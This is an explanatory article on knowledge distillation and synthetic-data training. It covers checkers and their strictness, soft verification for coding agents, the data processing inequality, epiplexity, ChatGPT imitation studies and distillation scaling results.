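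Yi and colleagues also analyse a chain of students in which the same checker filters every round. If the number of accepted answers keeps growing, the students converge on the checker's estimate, whatever the first teacher's estimate was. A stricter checker speeds up convergence but doesn't change the end point. The students therefore converge on the truth if the checker is unbiased. If it is slightly biased, their accuracy improves at first and then levels off or declines.

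One experiment used a network that generates images of handwritten digits, first trained on only 500 real images. A second network, trained to distinguish real images from generated ones, served as the checker and kept the most realistic 10% of the generated images for each digit. After 40 rounds of filtering and retraining, the generator scored 21.17 on a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, while a generator trained on all 60,000 real images scored 17.56. Without a checker, image quality deteriorated badly. The strongest checker had itself trained on the 60,000 real images, so the generator was learning about them indirectly. With checkers trained on fewer real images, image quality plateaued earlier or even declined.

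### How strict should the checker be?

A strict checker can do harm even when it has the true answers. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies a regression teacher that adds random noise of typical size σ to each answer, much as a language model does when it samples at a higher temperature. The checker accepts an answer if it is within δ of the truth.

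The error in an answer is the teacher's error on that question plus the added noise. An answer can therefore pass the checker either because the teacher was already nearly right or because the noise cancelled the teacher's error. The student learns something new mainly from the second kind of answer.

If the noise is larger than the teacher's typical error and the threshold is well below the noise, the accepted answers include many in which the noise cancelled the teacher's error, on all kinds of questions. When training updates the whole model, the error inherited from the teacher is multiplied by about (δ/σ)⁴, where δ is the threshold and σ is the size of the noise. A threshold half the size of the noise would reduce the inherited error to about a sixteenth, ignoring constants. If the noise is smaller than the threshold, and the threshold is smaller than the teacher's typical error, most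 accepted answers are to questions that the teacher already answered well. The student then inherits an error about as large as the teacher's, however many answers it is trained on.

So the best temperature depends on whether there is a checker. Without one, a low temperature helps because it removes mistakes that different experts make in different places. Some randomness is useful when there is a checker, because it produces different answers for the checker to select from, but too much raises the student's error. An intermediate amount of noise worked best in Sheen and Zhou's simulations.

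They find another disadvantage of strictness when training updates only part of the model, as engineers often do to save computing power. The teacher's errors in the frozen part cannot change and act as extra noise while the rest of the model learns. A tighter threshold makes the accepted answers more accurate but leaves fewer of them to average out this noise. When this extra noise is larger than the teacher's typical error, the student's error can therefore fall and then rise as the threshold tightens. In one simulation, the teacher learned 20 coefficients from 2,000 examples, and the student could update only ten of those coefficients. By their formulas, the two effects balance at a threshold of roughly √(10/2000), or 0.07, in units of the noise in the teacher's training data.

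A test on real data gave a similar result. The models predicted how similar people would judge two sentences to be, on a scale from 0 to 5. The teacher learned from 2,048 human ratings and generated 32,000 new ones, and the checker compared each new rating with a human rating of the same pair. Of the 11 thresholds tested for accepting a rating, an intermediate one worked best, whether training updated the whole linear model or half of it. When Sheen and Zhou fixed the number of accepted ratings at 3,048, a tight threshold worked best. This suggests that tight thresholds did worse in the first comparison because they accepted too few ratings, although noise in the human ratings may also have affected the results.

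### Answers that the teacher never gives

If a teacher has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one right answer in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. In 300 attempts it is 95%. If the chance is zero, no number of attempts will produce a right answer for the checker to accept.

An average success rate of 1% can hide this difference. The teacher might have a 1% chance of solving each problem, or it might always solve one problem in 100 and never solve the others. With 100 attempts at each problem, a perfect checker would find right answers to 63% of the problems in the first case but only 1% in the second.

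When right answers are rare, the checker must also be very accurate. A teacher with a 1% success rate gives, on average, one right answer and 99 wrong ones in 100 attempts. A checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones would pass an average of 0.9 right answers and 9.9 wrong ones. For half the accepted answers to be right, the checker would have to be 99 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one.

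### Easy problems, lucky answers and shared errors

The accepted set in the earlier example is 86% accurate overall, but it could be much less accurate on hard problems. Suppose half the problems are easy, with the teacher right 70% of the time, and half are hard, with the teacher right 10% of the time. The teacher's average is still 40%, and 86% of the accepted answers are still right. But only 21% of the accepted answers are to hard problems, and half of those are wrong, so the student gets fewer and less accurate examples of the problems the teacher most often gets wrong.

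Engineers can counter the imbalance by setting a quota for each type of problem. Yi and colleagues kept 10% of the images for each digit, because otherwise the digits that were easiest to generate would have dominated. Their checker still rejected the harder kinds of image disproportionately. A quota also doesn't make the accepted answers to hard problems more accurate.

A checker that looks only at final answers can accept right answers that rest on wrong reasoning. Suppose a teacher correctly works out 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. A quarter of the guesses are right, which adds 15 percentage points, so 55% of its answers pass a perfect check, and about 27% of those are lucky guesses. The lucky guesses do no harm to a student that trains only on the answers, but a student that also trains on the written reasoning will learn from faulty arguments. A proof verifier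 that checks every step avoids this problem.

A checker that makes the same mistakes as the teacher can make the training data worse. The teacher in the earlier example mislabels 60% of sarcastic film reviews and 2% of the others. A checker that accepts 90% of right labels and 10% of wrong ones would raise the accuracy of the labels on sarcastic reviews from 40% to 86%. But if the checker also misses sarcasm, and on these reviews accepts 90% of wrong labels and 10% of right ones, that accuracy falls to 7%. If a tenth of the reviews are sarcastic, overall accuracy still rises from 92.2% to 93.5% because the checker works well on the other reviews, so measuring only overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

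### Coding agents checked without tests

A coding agent is a language model that edits software by reading files and running commands. Tests are the natural checker for its work, but many codebases have few. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) replaced tests with soft verification, which compares two attempts by the same teacher.

1. The researchers tell the teacher that there is a certain type of problem related to a randomly chosen function, and the teacher changes the code.
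2. The teacher writes a description of its change, in the style of a request that a programmer might submit.
3. The teacher starts again from the original code and tries to reproduce the change from the description alone.
4. The checker calculates what share of the lines changed in the original attempt also appear in the new one, and accepts the new attempt if the share is high enough, for example at least half.

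The check measures whether the teacher is consistent, not whether the code works. If the teacher misunderstands the code in the same way both times, its two attempts will match and the mistake will pass the check.

The teacher was GLM-4.5-Air, with 110 billion parameters, and the student was Qwen 3-32B, with 32 billion. For each of three large codebases, the researchers trained a separate student on 3,000 accepted reproductions and 5,000 original attempts, which had not gone through soft verification. They scored both models on problems that users had reported, using the codebase's own tests. The models could process about 32,000 or 64,000 tokens (pieces of words) at a time.

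| Codebase | Teacher, 32,000 tokens | Student, 32,000 tokens | Student's lead | Student's lead with 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 51.2% | 52.2% | +1.0 | −2.0 |
| Sympy | 48.9% | 51.1% | +2.2 | −8.0 |
| Sphinx | 43.5% | 37.1% | −6.4 | −13.3 |

The two leads are small, and scores typically varied by 1.5 to 3 points between runs. Shen and colleagues have low confidence that the student matches its teacher. The student's scores are the best of three settings for an additional filter, which removed long edits and long tool outputs, and the best setting differed between codebases. Without that filter, the student scored below its teacher on all three codebases. On the full benchmark at 32,000 tokens, a student trained on data from 121 codebases scored 46.6%, below the same teacher's 50.5%.

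There is also little evidence that soft verification caused the gains. Shen and colleagues trained students on reproductions that had passed different thresholds, from no overlap required to a complete match, and found no statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.066). They attribute the students' leads on Django and Sympy to knowledge of the codebase stored in the student's parameters, whereas the teacher has to read the code afresh each time.

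They attribute the lack of an effect to the fact that a student can learn even from a failed attempt how to navigate a codebase and turn an instruction into an edit. They expect that checking may become necessary once a model has learned these skills. Across 1,036 benchmark evaluations, line overlap correlated very closely with the share of problems solved, which they take as evidence that overlap can stand in for tests. But each evaluation averages over hundreds of problems, so the correlation doesn't show how reliably overlap separates a correct edit from an incorrect one.

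## Is a student bounded by what its teacher knows?

A student cannot learn a fact that neither its teacher's outputs nor any other source reveals. But it can still be more accurate than its teacher. The teacher's outputs can contain enough information to produce better answers than the teacher gives, and the student's pretraining or a checker can supply information that the teacher never had.

### The argument for a bound

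A student that learns only from its teacher's outputs is processing them, and processing data cannot create information about the world. The student therefore cannot end up with more information about the right answers than the teacher had. This holds whatever the student's size, design or training method. *Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to synthetic data, which is training data that a model generates, and concludes that such data cannot contain more information than the combined datasets used for training.

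This argument relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem about mutual information. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Z*) is how much *Z* reveals about *X*. The conditional version, *I*(*X*; *Z*|*D*), is how much *Z* reveals about *X* to someone who already knows *D*. Both are measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

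Let *X* be the truth, such as which of many possible rules gives the correct labels. Let *T* be the teacher, *D* its outputs and *Z* the trained student. The argument assumes a chain,

*X* → *T* → *D* → *Z*,

in which each item depends on the earlier ones only through the item just before it. The proof follows Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*.

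1. The student learned about the truth only through the outputs, so it reveals nothing more to someone who already has them. In symbols, *I*(*X*; *Z*|*D*) = 0. Random choices during training, such as the order of the examples, make no difference because they have no connection with the truth.
2. The total information that *D* and *Z* contain about *X* is the same whichever of them comes first, so *I*(*X*; *D*) + *I*(*X*; *Z*|*D*) = *I*(*X*; *Z*) + *I*(*X*; *D*|*Z*).
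3. The second term is zero by step 1, which leaves *I*(*X*; *Z*) = *I*(*X*; *D*) − *I*(*X*; *D*|*Z*).
4. Mutual information is never negative, so *I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *D*).
5. The same steps for the truth, the teacher and its outputs give *I*(*X*; *D*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *T*). The student therefore has at most as much information about the truth as the teacher.

Li and colleagues prove the inequality for a model and its training data, and use it to explain why models get worse when they are retrained on their own outputs. Step 5 extends their chain back to include a separate teacher.

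The bound is easiest to see with an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday. If all 365 days are equally likely, the date contains about 8.5 bits of information. A teacher that has never come across the date would produce the same outputs whatever the date was, so its outputs contain none of those bits. A student with no other source will be right one time in 365, however large it is and however long it trains. If the teacher knows only that the birthday is in July, the best possible student will be right one time in 31.

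### How information differs from accuracy

The inequality limits the student's information, which is a different quantity from its accuracy. Suppose 90% of film reviews are favourable. A teacher that labels every review favourable is 90% accurate, but its labels contain no information about which reviews are unfavourable. A teacher that labels every review wrongly is 0% accurate, but its labels contain all the information, because with only two classes, reversing them gives the correct labels.

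A student can therefore be much more accurate than its teacher without having more information, if the teacher uses its information badly. Suppose that, when asked for someone's birthday, the teacher gives the right day 10% of the time and otherwise picks another day at random. In 1,000 answers, the right day will appear about 100 times and each wrong day only two or three times. A student that learns to give the most common answer will be right every time.

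The same is true of a teacher that is right 70% of the time on a two-class task and makes random errors. When the two classes are equally common, each of its labels contains only about 0.12 bits of the one bit needed to be certain of the answer. But a student that learns a general rule can combine many labels. Identifying one rule among a million takes about 20 bits, so 168 labels could in principle contain enough information. By Angluin and Laird's formula, about 21,900 labels are enough to make a student at least 90% accurate, with a 5% chance of failure.

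The chain does imply a limit on a student's accuracy, but that limit can be higher than the teacher's own accuracy. Averaged over the possible truths, a student that learns only from the teacher's outputs can be no more accurate than an ideal reader who sees all those outputs, knows how likely each possible truth was beforehand and how the teacher tends to err, and draws the best conclusion. The errors this reader would still make come from missing knowledge, and the teacher's other errors come from imperfect use of what it knows. For one particular truth, a student can still do better than the ideal reader if its inductive bias happens to suit that truth.

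A small gap in a teacher's knowledge can cause many errors. Suppose a tenth of reviews are sarcastic, and a teacher reverses the label of every sarcastic review but gets all the others right. Its labels would all be correct if sarcastic reviews meant what they literally said, so no analysis of the labels alone can reveal the mistake. A student that copies them is 90% accurate. The missing knowledge is the answer to one yes-or-no question, whether sarcastic reviews mean the opposite of what they say. A student that can recognise sarcasm could learn the answer from a single correctly labelled sarcastic review.

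The limits on exact copies of many experts and on squared error come instead from how the student trains and produces its answers, so changing the method, such as by using low-temperature sampling or rescaling, can avoid them.

### What a checker or a pretrained student adds

The inequality needs a further term if training also uses an external signal *S*, such as the decisions of a checker. The student then depends on *D* and *S* together, and Li and colleagues show that the bound becomes

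*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *D*) + *I*(*X*; *S*|*D*).

The added term is the information the signal provides about the truth beyond what the teacher's outputs provide. A label from the 70% accurate teacher provides 0.12 bits of information about the truth, and a perfect checker adds the other 0.88. A checker that accepts 90% of correct labels and 10% of incorrect ones adds about 0.46 bits.

The student's pretraining can also provide the external signal. Suppose the teacher writes that a woman was born on the anniversary of the first moon landing but can't give the date of the landing. The student's pretraining data included that date but didn't mention the woman. After training on the teacher's output, the student can work out her birthday, which neither model could do before. The closed chain from truth to student does not describe this case, because the student has a second source of information.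 The version of the bound given by Jiang and colleagues still applies, since their combined datasets can include the student's pretraining data, but it no longer limits the student to the teacher's information.

An external signal has to stay independent of the model it corrects. Li and colleagues describe a judge model that inferred from a conversation what rules a reply should follow, and then decided whether the reply followed them. They repeatedly retrained it on its own verdicts. The replies stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer of them each round and eventually rejected nearly all of them. Random errors matter less. Another of their judges scored each reply 16 times and gave the same verdict all 16 times for only 24% of replies, but training with it still produced a model that did well on new kinds of task. They attribute this to the random errors cancelling out. They give few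 details of either experiment.

Even when the information is available, a student may not use it. In a third example, Li and colleagues trained a judge to recognise correct solutions. By accident, all the correct solutions came from models that wrote at length and all the incorrect ones from models that wrote tersely. The data contained the information about correctness, but length and style fitted the same labels and were easier to learn, so the judge learned to recognise those instead. It kept improving on its training task while its accuracy on a balanced test levelled off, until the researchers mixed the sources.

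Li and colleagues also claim that synthetic data improves a model only when there is an external signal. This is true of information about the task, but it does not follow for accuracy. If a chess player's mistakes are random, a model that always chooses the player's most common move will play better than the player. Li and colleagues would count the player as an external signal for the model, but no new information about chess has come from outside the pair.

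### Which mechanisms add information?

| Mechanism | Effect on information | Source of any added information |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging out random errors | Uses the teacher's information better | None needed |
| Choosing the experts' most common answer | Uses the group's information better | None needed |
| Following specialists, or combining different experts' facts | Uses the group's information better, and can exceed what any one expert knows | The other experts |
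| An inductive bias that makes systematic errors hard to fit | Usually both | The student's design or pretraining |
| A larger student with early stopping | Uses the teacher's information better | Correct labels, if the engineer uses them to decide when to stop |
| Retrieval of abilities from pretraining | Adds information | The pretraining data |
| An external checker | Adds information | Tests, formal rules or a judge |

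Inductive bias is the hardest to classify. If a network's design suits images, that may be because its engineers already knew something about images, in which case their knowledge reaches the student through the design. The SentenceBERT features that kept a student from copying a keyword rule also brought in outside information, because they came from pretraining. But the student's features in the random-feature networks brought in no outside knowledge, so its gain came from better use of the teacher's outputs.

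A checker adds information only if its verdicts depend on something other than the teacher. The soft verification used for coding agents adds none, because it only compares the teacher's attempts with each other.

### What computation can add

The data processing inequality does not account for how much computation is needed to work something out. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so in this sense anyone who knows the rules already has all the information about those moves. Working out the best move in every position is far beyond any computer. The program AlphaZero started with only the rules and became stronger than any human by playing against itself, but by this measure it gained no information.

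Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that this is the wrong measure for learners with limited computing power. They propose to separate what such a learner can find out from data into structure, which it can learn, and apparent randomness, which it cannot. Consider every program *P* that can assign probabilities to possible datasets, and generate examples from them, within a time limit *T*. Let |*P*| be the program's length in bits, and let *P*\* be the program that minimises

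|*P*| + E[log₂(1/*P*(*x*))].

The second term is the average number of bits needed to record a dataset *x* using the program's predictions. A longer program is better only if it shortens the record by more than the length it adds. The epiplexity of the data is the length of the best program, |*P*\*|. The second term for that program, E[log₂(1/*P*\*(*x*))], is the time-bounded entropy, or the part of the data that looks random to this learner. A repeating string of zeros and ones has little of either, and a series of coin flips has a lot of entropy but almost no epiplexity.

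Finzi and colleagues' clearest experiment uses cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. The researchers ran three such rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. They estimated entropy and epiplexity from how training progressed, because nobody can search through all possible programs.

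| Rule | Progress in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Quickly reached the best possible predictions | Low | Low |
| 30 | None | High | Low |
| 54 | Kept improving with more computation | Medium | High |

The first row and the rule determine the final row, so by the data processing inequality the final row contains no further information. But working through 48 steps was too much computation for these models. With rule 54, simple computations produced patterns that the models could learn and use as shortcuts, such as structures that move along the row and collide.

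A student may also have to learn more than its teacher used to produce the data. Finzi and colleagues borrow the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's example of a detective story that names the murderer at the end. The author may have chosen the murderer first and added the clues afterwards, but a model that predicts the name has to work it out from the clues. They tested this with random sequences of eight symbols, in which the current symbol set the probabilities for the next. When they hid some of those probabilities, the model learned to estimate them from the sequence so far, although the program that generated the sequences contained no method for doing so.

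So a student could in principle exceed its teacher by working out consequences of what the teacher wrote, and the data processing inequality does not rule this out. The inequality still prevents the student from working out the stranger's birthday, however much it computes, because the birthday does not follow from anything the teacher wrote.

Epiplexity does not predict accuracy on a given task. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games with the final board position written either before or after the moves. Putting the board first gave the data higher epiplexity, and models trained on that version were much better at judging which side was ahead but no better at solving puzzles. Epiplexity is also defined without reference to the ground truth, so a teacher's consistent mistakes count as structure too. A student could learn a great deal of that structure without becoming more accurate.

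### Imitations of ChatGPT

In 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's outputs and reported that they had nearly matched it. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this claim with students of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. In blind comparisons, crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the students scored no higher than they had before imitation training, and sometimes lower.

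The students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model also used one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained student 81%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Raters without specialist knowledge could easily mistake this style for accuracy, so a preference test is a poor way to measure whether a student has caught up with its teacher.

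Imitating ChatGPT on a narrower task worked better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions and answers like those in the Natural Questions test, and trained separate students on them. These are the test scores.

| Training | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 17 | 20 |
| Varied ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
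| Questions and answers like those in the test | 22 | 27 |
| ChatGPT itself | 31 | 31 |

The larger student closed 7 points of its 11-point gap with ChatGPT. The 6,000 examples probably contained few of the facts in the test, so much of the gain may have come from learning to answer such questions with knowledge from pretraining. This fits the view of Gudibande and colleagues that fine-tuning mostly helps a model extract knowledge it already has. They add that imitating a better-informed teacher may train a student to guess, because the student has to give confident answers about things it has no knowledge of.

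The paper describes imitation models as "roughly upper-bounded" by the model they imitate, but its experiments did not test that limit, because every student started well below its teacher and stayed below it on the knowledge tests. The students were held back by how little they knew, whereas in weak-to-strong generalization the student is the more capable model. The study is good evidence that a modest amount of imitation does not transfer broad knowledge, at least with the models and methods of 2023.

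### Comparisons with training on correct answers

Later studies of distillation often compare a student trained on a teacher's outputs with one trained on correct answers. This comparison doesn't show whether the student exceeds its teacher, because a student can clearly beat its teacher and still do much worse than it would have with correct answers.

In the largest of these studies, *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters to predict the next piece of a text, using either the real text or a teacher's probabilities as the target. They scored the models by cross-entropy on real text, where lower is better. Students often did better with a teacher than with real text when training data was limited, but real text was always at least as good given enough data or computation. When the computation used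 to train the teacher was also counted, and the teacher had no other use, training on real text was always the better choice.

In some of these experiments, the student had a lower cross-entropy than its teacher. The formula that Busbridge and colleagues fitted to their results cannot represent such cases. It sets the student's cross-entropy equal to the teacher's plus a positive amount that shrinks to zero as the student's size and data grow without limit. They chose this form because an unlimited student should be able to model any teacher. The formula's predictions were typically within about 1% of the measured values, but it is not independent evidence that a teacher's score is a limit, because it assumes that limit.

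They also found that improving the teacher eventually made the student worse, because the student could no longer match the teacher's predictions. These students were limited by their own ability to learn rather than by what the teacher knew.

*Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation* (Xie, Schmidt and Duchi, 2026) offers an explanation for why a teacher's help fades. In one of the models, the teacher knows the exact average outcome for every input, and the student sees only part of each input. The researchers prove that the student reaches the same solution whether it trains on the teacher's predictions or on real outcomes, but it gets there faster with the predictions.

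This is because the teacher's predictions don't include the randomness of individual outcomes. Suppose each of 1,000 patients has a 70% chance of recovery. A student that learns from their outcomes will estimate that chance with a typical error of about 1.4 percentage points, while one that learns from an ideal teacher gets 70% from a single prediction. In a test with small language models, distillation took fewer training steps to reach the same score, and the reduction was largest on the least predictable text. Xie and colleagues assume that the teacher is as accurate as possible, so no student in their proofs can be more accurate.

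*Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in models trained to follow instructions. The teacher had 70 billion parameters and the main student eight billion. Both learned from the same collection of up to 939,000 instructions with answers. With 10,000 examples, learning from the teacher raised students' average scores on five tests by up to 5 points more than learning from the collection's own answers. The difference disappeared when students used the whole collection.

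| Model, with the whole collection | Average score |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 66.4 |
| Student trained on the collection's answers | 51.6 |
| Student trained with the teacher | 51.5 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that the teacher had little left to add because it had learned from the same examples as the student. When they replaced it with a much more broadly trained teacher, the student gained about 4 points, even with the whole collection. In terms of the data processing inequality, the new teacher supplied information that the collection did not contain. The improved student still scored about 11 points below the original teacher, so the fading benefit in this study was an advantage over training on the collection's own answers, not over the teacher.
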